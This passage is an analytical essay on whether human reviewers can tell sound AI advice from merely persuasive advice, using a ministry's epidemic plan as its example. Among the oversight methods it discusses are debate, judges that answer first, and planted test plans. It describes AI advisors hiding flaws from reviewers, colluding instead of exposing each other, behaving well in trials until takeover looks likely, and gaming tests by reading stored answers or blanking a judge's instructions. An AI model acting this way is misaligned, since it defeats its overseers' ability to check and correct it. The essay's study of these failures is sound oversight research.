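Persuasiveness is a danger only when it doesn't depend on whether the advice is sound. People can also change their minds because they have heard a good reason. In the fund experiment, people who heard a chatbot promote the better fund made far fewer mistakes than people who heard nothing. Similarly, people distinguished true headlines from false ones better after correct feedback with an explanation than after a correct label alone.

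The same kind of argument can inform or mislead. The chatbots in the fund experiment talked about the providers' fees in about 91% of conversations, and the researchers had given them no persuasion tactics. A chatbot could truthfully tell a large investor that the worse provider charged a third as much for each purchase. This would mislead only because it left out the larger cost of the percentage fee. A reader of the conversation could not classify the statement as manipulative without doing the calculation the investor had failed to do.

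People may notice bad advice slightly more often than their choices suggest. On a five-point scale, participants gave the neutral chatbot an average satisfaction rating of 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The bank's chatbot received 3.98 and 3.76. These differences are too small to identify bad advice in a single conversation, but a drop in average ratings over many conversations might show that an advisor had begun to promote worse options.

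### Expertise, stakes and selection

A ministry's experts would have more knowledge, more time and more reason to be careful than most of these participants. In a study that paid £4.46 on average, choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested everything only about 2% of the fund's final value. People chose correctly more often when the gap between the funds was larger, so the false-pass rate might fall when more is at stake. The effect of expertise is harder to predict. The consultants were professionals, but the published account gives no pass rates for them, and the program reviewers Wen and colleagues studied were students in the field.

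The advice in most of these experiments was also easier to resist than advice selected for its effect on reviewers. Nobody ran thousands of conversations about the two funds to select the most persuasive arguments. Danry and colleagues chose among several explanations for each headline, but they used an automatic filter for relevance and repetition and did not test which explanations people believed.

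Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to testing advice selected to persuade its reviewer. In some conversations, a reward model picked the reply it predicted would be most convincing. According to The Decoder, this raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points on average, more than the 1.59 points gained from training a model with ten times as much computing power. With such methods, Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for many organisations to run themselves, could be as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o. A ministry could therefore receive highly persuasive advice from a system that has far less knowledge than the best available models.

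## Can reviewers check soundness rather than appearance?

Reviewers can directly check the soundness of some kinds of advice, but they can't do this for most of an epidemic plan. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, however persuasive its author is, but nobody can check a forecast of how people will respond to school closures that way. Several methods make a reviewer's verdict depend less on how convincing the advice is, and some have worked well in experiments. The methods work best where the reviewer could have answered the question anyway, or where mistakes show up quickly and do little damage.

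### Is checking easier than producing?

A plausibility check would matter much less if people could verify advice that they could not have produced. In 2022, Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that they cannot do so where it matters most, which is when an artificial general intelligence (AGI) plans a pivotal act. Such an act would be drastic enough to end the danger from hostile AI. He concluded that "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable".

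Yudkowsky argues that a very capable system considers options people do not think of, and that its advice takes effect in a world people only partly understand. The advice is useful, he says, because the system knows that the recommended steps lead to the result people want, which people don't know themselves. Without that knowledge, they cannot work out what else the steps will do. He compares this to showing a thirteenth-century reader the design of an air conditioner. The reader would not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics that nobody knew at the time.

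Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In practical research, he wrote, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* relies on the same principle in its plan to have AI systems do alignment research that people then evaluate. For example, recognising a good computer science paper takes less skill than writing one, and testing a quantum computer is easier than building one.

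Yudkowsky's standard, that people can work out all the results of a plan, is stricter than a reviewer needs. Nobody can do that for human plans either, and the ministry only has to rule out serious harm. The thirteenth-century reader could also test the air conditioner by switching it on and feeling the air.

But Christiano's comparison doesn't settle whether reviewers can check soundness, because checking can be easier than producing and still be too hard. If writing a sound plan took ten years of training and checking it took five, experts with two years of training could do neither. John Wentworth, a critic of Christiano's view, describes roughly this disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. His best guess is that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy in some sense, not just easier than producing.

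Computer science supplies a case where checking is harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Critics of Christiano's view use this case to argue that the rule seems universal because people mostly think about problems whose solutions are easy to check. The newsletter Computer Things points out a way round part of the difficulty. If the author says how many steps the program takes, a reviewer can run it for that many steps and see whether it has stopped. (This doesn't help if the number is astronomically large.)

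A reviewer can therefore send back any advice that doesn't come with a manageable way to check it. The ministry could adopt this rule, but it would lose any good plan that has no short justification, and those may be the plans it most needs a very capable advisor for.

The critics' objection is stronger when the advisor wants to mislead, because the advisor can hide a flaw anywhere and the reviewer has to check everything. Defenders of Christiano's view answer that delegation can work without the reviewer catching every flaw, as long as there is a fair chance of catching one. They also argue that faking good work is often harder than doing it, since the easiest way to make a computer chip that passes every test may be to make a good chip.

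Both answers hold for routine plans, where the ministry can survive a mistake and replace the advisor. A fair chance of catching a flaw is not enough if approving one flawed plan would be a catastrophe. Christiano agrees that people probably could not safely let an arbitrarily intelligent system pursue any fixed reward as hard as possible. He is most hopeful about training in which the evaluation improves along with the system.

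### A proof, a program and an epidemic plan

Proofs fit Christiano's view best. When an author writes a proof in a formal language, a simple program can check each step, and neither the author's reputation nor the style has any effect. People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. Proofs in ordinary prose are less secure. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. (Kempe's argument does show that five colours are enough.)

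Reviewers can only partly check whether software is sound. They can run a program, but their tests cover only some inputs, while a claim that it has no security holes covers every possible attack. A claim that it has a particular hole is much easier to check, because whoever makes the claim can demonstrate the attack. One critic of Christiano's view argued that people would rarely notice the flaws that are hardest to recognise, so a lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. A defender cited a contest for innocent-looking code that does something malicious. In the entries he had looked at, laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. But fixing every reported flaw does not show that none remain.

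The epidemic plan is closest to Yudkowsky's case. The ministry's experts can check that the staff rosters add up, that the cited studies exist and that the plan doesn't count the same ventilator twice. They cannot prove that parents will keep children at home when schools close, or test the plan on a whole epidemic beforehand. Even a correct objection may be impossible to confirm. Someone who warns in spring that the vaccine's protection will fade by winter cannot demonstrate it then, the way a person can show that a computer is insecure by breaking into it.

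### Answering before reading the advice

A reviewer who reads a fluent answer may adopt its reasoning while trying to check it. To prevent this, reviewers can write their own answer before reading the advice, then compare the two. Zhou found this to be the best defence against the convincing wrong answers that training had produced.

Zhou compared two sets of instructions for an AI judge. When the judge had to work through the problem with the proposed answer in view, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%, even though the proposed answer could stay in view. When Zhou used this second kind of judgement as the reward in training, the model did not learn to produce wrong answers that the judge would accept.

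A simple limit explains the result. Suppose the judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts the proposed one only if the two match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

false-pass rate ≤ the judge's own error rate

where both rates apply to the problems that the advisor got wrong. In Zhou's experiment the judge's error rate on these was about 7%, and the false-pass rate was lower still because two wrong answers to an arithmetic problem seldom match. A judge that accepts more wrong answers than this limit allows cannot be answering independently.

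The judge's error rate was low partly because of the study's design. The judge could solve most of the problems, and Zhou had discouraged the answering model from reasoning. The ministry is in the opposite position, because its advisor knows more than its experts do.

Gozel tested the method where the judge was less reliable, in the programming experiment in which a judge praised a faulty line of code. For each of two runs, the table shows how many of 96 programs scored highly but failed hidden tests.

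| Task | Judge reads the program first | Judge solves the task first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging ranges of numbers | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Interpreting durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the second task, the judge's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed durations. In one run, the search then settled on programs with an average score of 0.99 that did exactly as well on the hidden tests as the judge's solution, about 67%.

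The judge may have succeeded on the first task partly by luck, since it solved that task in only one of three separate attempts. A judge that succeeds a third of the time would commit to a correct solution in both runs only one time in nine. Three attempts are also too few to measure the success rate well.

Gozel recommends asking the judge to solve some of the tasks beforehand and scoring its answers with hidden tests. This cost about 15 pence for the more expensive judge and showed that neither judge could solve the task on which the method failed. Few developers seem to use the method, which makes the judge commit to an answer first. Gozel examined 27 standard judge configurations in nine evaluation packages from eight vendors. Three were for subjective tasks, where the method has no clear meaning, and none of the other 24 used it. Nine of the 24 told the judge to reason step by step with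 the answer in view, which is the version that Zhou found ineffective.

Suppose an advisor is right on 90 of 100 questions and the ministry's experts, working alone, are right on 60. The ministry acts only when the two answers match. If their errors are unrelated, and two wrong answers match a quarter of the time, it acts on 55 answers, of which one is unsound. But suppose the advisor's 10 mistakes are all familiar policies that the experts would also have chosen. The ministry then acts on 70 answers, of which 10 are unsound. Screening has raised the unsound share from 10% of all the advisor's answers to 14% of those the ministry acts on.

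In both cases the ministry also rejects at least 30 sound answers. Experts who commit to vaccinating the elderly first will reject the plan to vaccinate schoolchildren first, even if it would save more lives. They could investigate a mismatch instead of rejecting the answer, but they would then have to read the advisor's explanation, and a persuasive one could influence them again.

The method may work better for parts of a plan than for the whole. Before reading the plan, the experts could write down how well they think the vaccine works in people over 80 and how many nurses each district has. If the advisor's figures differ, the experts may be able to check those specific figures against other sources.

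### Splitting advice into parts

Reviewers can also check each part of a plan separately, ideally with different people judging different parts. Nobody is then persuaded by the story as a whole, and a strong argument can't make a weak assumption within it seem more credible. Formal proofs show how well this can work, because a long proof needs no harder steps than a short one. Christiano expects early powerful systems to work in a related way. Developers would train them on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large projects.

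However, small chances of error in each part add up. If a plan depends on 200 claims and each has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 82%. Likewise, if rejecting one claim meant rejecting the whole plan, experts who wrongly reject 1% of true claims would reject 87% of sound plans of this length.

A plan can also fail even though every part looks sound. For example, two districts might each rely on the other's hospital for overflow patients, and each part passes if the reviewer assumes that the other hospital has room. In a proof, the author has to state every assumption that a step uses, so a checker can see whether the steps fit together. Epidemic plans don't have to state their assumptions this way, so someone has to decide which connections between the parts to examine. If the advisor divides up its own plan, it could leave the dangerous connection out of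 every part.

### Reviewers whose errors are independent

Adding reviewers stops many more unsound plans if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, but reviewers often respond to the same features. Suppose half of all unsound plans are crude and half are polished, and each of three reviewers accepts 10% of the crude ones and 90% of the polished ones. Each reviewer then accepts 50% of unsound plans overall. If their mistakes were independent, 12.5% of unsound plans would get past all three, but in this example 36.5% would, almost all of them polished.

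Zhou proves more generally that if every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, and an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer, then no way of counting the votes will reliably reject the most plausible wrong answers. Hiring more reviewers of the same kind cannot solve this problem, but a reviewer who examines something other than plausibility can.

Correlation between the judges' errors explains only part of Zhou's result. Three judges from different developers all accepted 581 of the wrong answers, or 55%. If their errors had been independent, all three would still have accepted about 497, or 47%. Most of the failure came from each judge accepting too many wrong answers, so the ministry needs to know how often each reviewer is wrong as well as how often they are wrong on the same answer.

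Agreement between reviewers measures neither soundness nor appearance. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score writing by 32 language models. One piece was an investor pitch for a for-profit school tutoring company in China. The judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its presentation, although China had banned such businesses in 2021.

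The researchers then made each judge write down relevant knowledge and its own likely biases before scoring. Claude's score for the pitch fell from 9.3 to 6.5, and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7. Gemini still gave it 9.9 and praised it for turning the restrictions into an advantage.

Agreement between the judges generally fell under this procedure. For writing by DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between their scores dropped from 0.64 to 0.43. Song and colleagues conclude that the earlier agreement came largely from shared reactions to surface features. That is plausible, but the procedure also had each judge write its own scoring guide, which would lower agreement by itself. They argue that the drop was not just noise, because agreement rose for educational and academic writing, where professional standards are clearer. However, lower agreement does not show that the new scores were more accurate.

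Three virologists on the ministry's panel who read the same briefing notes may all miss a staffing problem that a hospital manager would see at once. Choosing reviewers with different knowledge helps more than adding reviewers, provided the manager can reject a plan the virologists like.

### A second system that argues against the advice

In debate, a second AI system looks for flaws in the advice, and a human panel judges the exchange. This relies on a particular flaw being much easier to confirm than the absence of flaws, as it is in software. The panel no longer has to find the flaws itself, but it must tell real objections from invented ones.

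Suppose 80 of 100 plans are sound, and the panel alone approves 80% of the sound plans and 60% of the unsound ones. The second system, the critic, objects to every plan. It finds the real flaw in 70% of the unsound plans and invents a flaw in all the others, including the sound ones. If the objection convinces the panel, the panel rejects a plan it would otherwise have approved. Objections that identify a real flaw convince the panel 90% of the time.

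| How often an invented objection convinces the panel | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved | Unsound share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 64 | 12 | 15.8% |
| 15% | 54.4 | 3.9 | 6.7% |
| 50% | 32 | 2.6 | 7.6% |
| 90% | 6.4 | 1.2 | 15.8% |

The critic helps as long as real objections convince the panel more often than invented ones. In the last row, both are equally convincing, so the ministry approves nine tenths less advice but is no better at telling sound advice from unsound.

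Debate has some experimental support. Zhou cites 2024 work by Kenton and colleagues in which weak AI judges supervised stronger models, and debate gave better results than consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. More recent findings on persuasion make it harder to predict how debate would work with human judges. In the 2026 experiments where AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters, skill at persuasion did not depend on being right. Two equally skilled systems might cancel each other out, so that the panel decides on the facts, or both might leave the panel confused.

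Some flaws are also hard to explain briefly. If a forecast combines 200 assumptions and the error comes from how several of them interact, a critic may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the panel why. An honest critic would then sound much the same as one making up a complicated objection.

In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky objects that sufficiently intelligent systems would cooperate instead of exposing each other. In his example, an AI that secretly wants staples designs a machine, and one that secretly wants paperclips checks it. The designer could offer to share the universe with any checker that lets the design through. This requires systems that can verify each other's commitments, which is far beyond anything in the experiments here. Review can also fail more simply, without any agreement, if the ministry uses two copies of one model, because the critic may miss a flaw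 for the same reason the advisor did.

Another risk is that a model that revises its plan after each objection may end up satisfying the reviewer instead of solving the problem. Wahi (2026) notes this risk in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, which describes a system where a model whose proposal fails review can try up to three times and keeps the earlier objections in memory. The ministry could reduce the risk by giving the final version to a critic that had no part in the revisions.

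### Small, reversible trials

The most direct way to avoid being persuaded is to try the advice and measure what happens. The ministry could start a plan in ten districts and compare them with ten similar ones, though it cannot rehearse the epidemic. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about the limits of this approach. Christiano accepts that people must succeed on the first attempt where failure would be fatal, but thinks they can learn a great deal from experiments before then.

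In Wahi's system, one AI model proposes changes to the instructions that another model follows for tasks such as reviewing contracts. A third model checks each proposal, but fixed mechanical rules can block a proposal it approves, and the system keeps a change only if the measured pass rate does not fall. No part of the system can both propose a change and carry it out. Wahi reports that these rules limited the damage from many failures in practice, but the work is a field report without a controlled comparison.

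Measurements can mislead too. In an early prototype, a model that was supposed to improve a judge's scoring instructions replaced them with a meaningless placeholder. The judge then produced text without scores, and the software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. These 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the change. In another case, AI agents passed every test by reading stored answers, although their true success rate was 68%.

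Wahi's remedy for such cheating is to include test cases that no honest system can pass, so that a perfect score suggests cheating. The ministry could similarly measure outcomes that are hard to manipulate, such as deaths in the whole district rather than deaths in hospital, which would fall if the plan had hospitals send dying patients home.

Even honestly collected data can fail to reveal moderate harm. Suppose the ten comparison districts have 500 deaths in a month and the plan causes 10% more. The trial districts would be expected to have 550 deaths, but chance alone typically makes two such totals differ by about 32. The extra 50 deaths would often not stand out, even if the districts were otherwise identical.

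Rare harm is harder to detect. If the plan leads to disaster in one district in 100, a trial in ten districts has about a 10% chance of revealing it. The ministry would need about 300 districts to have a 95% chance. A trial also misses harm that appears after it ends. For example, a one-month trial of a vaccine schedule would not show that protection fades after six months. But a longer trial gives the disease more time to spread elsewhere. If cases double every week, the rest of the country would start the plan with 16 times as many cases after a four-week trial.

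Trials are least useful for irreversible decisions. The ministry can let the advisor schedule staff in one hospital for a month, but that differs in kind from giving it permanent control of every hospital. Yudkowsky argues that a system might not seriously consider turning on its makers until it expects to succeed. Such an advisor would behave well in a trial without pretending.

The other checks do not require waiting for harm, so the ministry can still use them before an irreversible decision, but it has little way of knowing how well they work there. Gozel's inexpensive test of a judge requires questions with known answers, and the ministry has none for harms that are rare or take years to appear. It can measure how often its experts are right about next month's hospital admissions, but it cannot measure in the same way how often they, or an AI critic, would recognise a plan that leaves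 the country unable to run its hospitals without the advisor ten years later.

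## When should a decision-maker act on advice that has passed?

A decision-maker should act on approved advice if the expected gain from sound advice exceeds the expected loss from unsound advice. The probabilities in this rule are those for advice that has passed, not for advice in general:

P(sound | passed) × gain from sound advice > P(unsound | passed) × average loss from unsound advice that passes

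The rule measures gains and losses against doing nothing new, so it needs adjusting if doing nothing is itself costly.

In the three-class example, the panel approved 657 of 1,000 plans, of which 630 were sound, 8 careless and 19 manipulative. Suppose again that a sound plan brings 20 units of benefit and a careless one does 1 unit of harm. Each approved plan then has an expected gain of about 19.2 units before counting harm from manipulation. If a manipulative plan does 100 units of harm, the expected loss from manipulation is 2.9 units, so the ministry should act on approved plans. If a manipulative plan does more than about 663 units of harm, the ministry should not act on them, even though each is 96% likely to be sound.

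### Four policies

The ministry could also adopt every plan unscreened, or adopt approved plans only in a limited or reversible form, such as for one month in a few districts. Suppose limited adoption keeps 25% of the benefit of a sound plan and causes 5% of the harm of an unsound one. The table gives the total gain from the 1,000 plans.

| Harm per manipulative plan | Adopt everything | Adopt what passes | Adopt what passes, in limited form | Adopt nothing | Best policy |
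|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15,920 | 10,692 | 3,055 | 0 | Everything |
| 500 | 7,920 | 3,092 | 2,675 | 0 | Everything |
| 1,000 | −2,080 | −6,408 | 2,200 | 0 | Limited form |
| 5,000 | −82,080 | −82,408 | −1,600 | 0 | Nothing |

Adopting everything is best if a manipulative plan does less than about 775 units of harm. Limited adoption is best between about 775 and 3,300 units, and adopting nothing is best above that.

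Adopting whatever passes is never the best policy here, because the panel rejects 270 sound plans but stops only one manipulative plan. If a less cautious panel approved 99% of the sound plans and kept the other pass rates the same, adopting what passes would be the best of the four policies when a manipulative plan did between about 110 and 740 units of harm.

Only one of the 343 plans that the original panel rejected was manipulative. If each manipulative plan does 1,000 units of harm, adopting the rejected plans and ignoring the approved ones would gain 4,328 units, more than any policy in the table. The ministry could not sensibly do this without knowing the panel's pass rates, and an advisor that learned of the practice could start writing plans for the panel to reject. Still, the result shows how little the panel protects the ministry from manipulative plans, which matter most.

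Limited adoption works in the example because it cuts harm much more than benefit. If it let through 25% of both, it would start losing at the same point as full adoption, about 663 units. This could happen if the harm from a one-month trial appeared only years later, or if the trial gave the advisor access that the ministry could not take back.

### How review can do harm by raising trust

The table treats the panel only as a filter, but a panel's approval also affects what people are willing to do. Suppose a manipulative plan does 1,000 units of harm, and district officials would ignore the advisor, neither gaining nor losing, if nobody reviewed its plans. If they trust the panel, they adopt the 657 plans it approves and lose 6,408 units, even though the panel stopped 73 unsound plans.

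Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments are wrong to rely on people to catch algorithms' errors. Of the 41 policy documents he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". All three approaches assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, but Green found that most research contradicts this. For example, police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. Green concludes that oversight policies give "a false sense of security" and shift the blame for failures from agency leaders to frontline staff.

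Most of Green's evidence concerns risk scores and similar predictions, not advisors that argue their case. He also cites some contrary evidence, an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But the attitude he describes is easy to find among users of newer systems. One of the researchers in the study of Boston Consulting Group employees told Walsh that pharmaceutical executives had said of adopting language models in their organisations, "Well, we have humans in the loop, so what's the big deal?"

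In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students, to predict American pupils' scores in a mathematics test, using a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. Participants knew that the two sources were equally accurate. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

Letting participants adjust the model's recommendations raised the share of choices in favour of the model from 66% to 73%. It also raised participants' confidence in their predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100. Yet their predictions became slightly worse, missing the true result by an average of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4. Participants adjusted the recommendations with the largest errors less often than those with smaller errors (60% versus 64%), and by smaller amounts.

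The loss of accuracy was small, and the participants had no information that the model lacked. A profile that misled the model would probably have misled them too. The ministry's panel is in the same position whenever it judges a plan from the advisor's summary.

More trust is an advantage when the advice is good. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with customers of a large German savings bank. Customers followed investment advice more closely when a banker had the final say over it than when it came from an AI system alone, especially for riskier investments. The bankers' involvement did not change the average quality of the advice, and customers ended up better off because they followed it more. But a follow-up experiment suggested that they trusted the advice for emotional reasons, not because they thought the banker had improved it.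 If so, they would presumably follow bad advice more closely too.

*Human oversight of AI*, a review article in In-Mind, finds strong evidence that adding a person makes people more willing to adopt AI, but only limited evidence that it reduces the risks. Adding a person does not always increase trust, however. In an experiment reported in *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), people read the same investment report under different labels. They found it least credible when it was labelled "human-supervised AI", and the labels had no effect on what they invested. In a second experiment, a report's credibility depended mainly on whether readers believed someone competent had reviewed it. An epidemic panel of well-known experts would give that impression whether or not it could detect manipulative plans.

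Some reviewers may not check the advice at all. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly used an AI system for surveying research literature said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking.

Clearer labels can prevent part of the harm. In their second study of news headlines, Pennycook and colleagues marked some true headlines as true and some false ones as false. Readers no longer gave unmarked headlines extra trust, because they could tell an unchecked headline from a verified one. The ministry could likewise mark each plan as approved, rejected or not reviewed. This would stop officials from trusting plans nobody had examined, but the 19 manipulative plans would still be marked as approved.

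### Discounting advice by its origin

The satisficer's curse that Marks described is a reason to discount an approved plan. How much the ministry should discount it depends on how the plan was written and chosen, which may not be clear from its text.

If a plan has a plausibility of 2.64 in the earlier model, where soundness and persuasiveness each have mean 0 and variance 1, the ministry should expect a soundness of 1.32. If it then learns that training on the panel's verdicts has made all of the advisor's plans one unit more persuasive but no sounder, it should expect a soundness of only 0.82. If training has instead raised the variance of persuasiveness from 1 to 4, it should expect 0.53, even though the panel could read the same words in all three cases.

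If the ministry knows a plan's exact score and has already discounted it correctly for luck, learning that the plan was the best of 100 changes nothing in this model. But the ministry usually hears only that a plan passed, and it does not know the distributions. The number of failed attempts is then evidence about whether the question has a sound answer. In the earlier example, five rejections raised the chance that no sound answer existed from 10% to 92%. A large search also makes it more likely that the winner is a rare kind of plan that the ministry's model of errors leaves out.

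A decision-maker should discount approved advice further if the advisor revised it after seeing why it was rejected. Suppose the advisor sees the panel's objections to the 343 rejected plans and revises them all until they pass. The revisions fix half of the 72 careless plans but only make the mistake harder to spot in the other half. Of the 343 revised plans, 37 (10.8%) are unsound, compared with 4.1% of the plans that passed at the first attempt. The revisions may well be worthwhile anyway, because they give the ministry many more sound plans.

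A ministry that wants to apply such discounts needs a record of what the advisor's training rewarded, which objections it had seen, and how many plans it generated, including any it discarded privately. The advisor's own account would be more advice that the ministry cannot verify, so the record would have to come from the developer's logs.

### Should very high plausibility lower confidence?

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that unanimous evidence can become less convincing as it accumulates. One of its examples is a Roman pot dug up in Britain that is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it is right 70% of the time. However, 1% of pots come from makers who added the element. These pots test positive 90% of the time, and half are Italian.

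The pot is about 95% likely to be British after five positive results in a row, but only about 62% likely after twenty. An ordinary British pot would almost certainly have failed at least one of the twenty tests, so this one probably came from one of the unusual makers, and the tests provide no evidence about where those makers worked.

The same calculation applies to witnesses who identify a suspect in a police line-up. Gunn and colleagues used experimental data in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent one 13% of the time. They assumed that a badly run line-up would lead witnesses to pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are badly run, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Gunn and colleagues compare this with an ancient Jewish rule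 under which a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant if all of them voted to convict. They recommend an upper threshold for evidence as well as a lower one wherever a failure like a badly run line-up is possible.

The same happens if the ministry adds panels to the earlier chain, each with the pass rates from the three-class example. A plan that three panels approve is still about 95% likely to be sound, but that probability falls to 68% after ten approvals and 46% after thirteen, because manipulative plans pass each panel more often than sound ones do.

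This depends on several assumptions:

- There is a hidden condition that affects every reviewer at once, such as manipulation or a shared misleading briefing.
- Approval is more likely under that condition than it is for ordinary sound advice. If reviewers approved sound plans 99% of the time, each further approval would raise confidence.
- Apart from the hidden condition, the reviewers judge independently.
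- Advice that benefits from the condition is often unsound. In a variation on the pot example, 80% of the unusual pots are British, and confidence settles at 80% instead of 50%.

Gunn and colleagues also treat the condition as either present or absent, though they note that real biases come in degrees. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) describes a related model in which one more piece of supporting evidence makes a hypothesis less probable.

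A single very high score differs from many approvals. In the earlier model with normal errors, a higher score always means a sounder plan on average. Confidence should fall only if extreme scores are more typical of manipulative plans than of sound ones, which the ministry may suspect but can rarely measure. An advisor could also easily get round an automatic rule against perfect plans by adding a harmless flaw for one reviewer to object to. When reviewers are unusually unanimous, the ministry would do better to add a different kind of check, such as having a hospital manager test the staffing figures.

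### Planting unsound advice to measure the check

All of these calculations need pass rates, which the ministry could estimate by secretly adding plans with known flaws to the real ones, counting how many the panel approves, and withdrawing them before anyone acts. This would be one way to meet Green's demand that agencies show evidence their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. If the panel approved 5 of 50 planted plans, the estimated pass rate for flawed plans would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. The ministry should also plant sound plans that look strange, to find out how often the panel rejects good advice.

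Planted flaws tend to make the panel look better than it is, because someone at the ministry had to think of each one, so the planted plans mostly resemble the careless ones. The most harmful real plans have flaws that nobody at the ministry would think of, and are presented in a way that has already won approval. In the three-class example, a test with planted flaws might give a pass rate of 10%, which is the rate for careless plans. If the ministry applied that rate to manipulative plans too, it would expect to approve 2 of them instead of 19. Under the rule for acting, it would then keep adopting approved plans until the harm from each manipulative plan reached about 6,300 units, when it should have stopped at 663.

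The estimate gets worse if the advisor learns from the panel, because its plans change while the planted ones stay the same. Gunn and colleagues describe a similar problem in cryptography, where software tests whether a number is prime. An attacker can supply a number that is hard to recognise as composite, so error rates for randomly chosen numbers underestimate the risk.

The ministry could make its test harder by producing the planted plans the way real ones arise. It could give a copy of the advisor a policy known to be bad, ask for a hundred plans defending it, and plant the ones a second panel finds most convincing. Researchers did something similar in the fund experiment. They told a chatbot to promote the worse fund, and about 65% of people chose it. Even this harder test covers only policies already known to be bad, so it gives a minimum for the false-pass rate on manipulative plans,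 and the true rate may be much higher.

### Refusing the advice

Under the rule, refusal is the right policy when the possible loss is large enough and the ministry cannot limit it. Refusal also avoids false reassurance, because there is no approval for anyone to trust. Green similarly argues that agencies should improve or stop using algorithms that officials would not trust without frequent overrides. He does not favour a general ban, because algorithms can make decisions more accurate and consistent.

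A decision-maker who refuses advice that has passed gives up the sound advice along with the bad, and others may use it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that people who distrust very capable AI systems will move more slowly and lose out to people who trust them. How much this matters depends on the field. A health ministry loses nothing when a neighbouring country handles an epidemic well, but a company or an army may lose a great deal when a rival plans better.

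Competition raises the loss that a decision-maker should be willing to risk, but there is still a limit. Suppose the ministry loses an extra 5 units for each sound plan it turns down, because a rival benefits from similar advice. Adopting the approved plans is then better than refusing them as long as a manipulative plan does less than about 829 units of harm, up from 663. The rival faces the same danger from its own advisor, so trusting the advice more than a rival does may lead to disaster rather than an advantage.

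Refusal may not keep manipulation out either. The same forum post points out that a politician who avoids AI systems will still read staff memos, web pages and messages from constituents that such systems wrote or influenced. A ministry that formally refused the advisor's plans could therefore still follow one if an official read it elsewhere and proposed it as their own idea. The panel would then have no record that the plan came from the advisor, and no reason to discount it.
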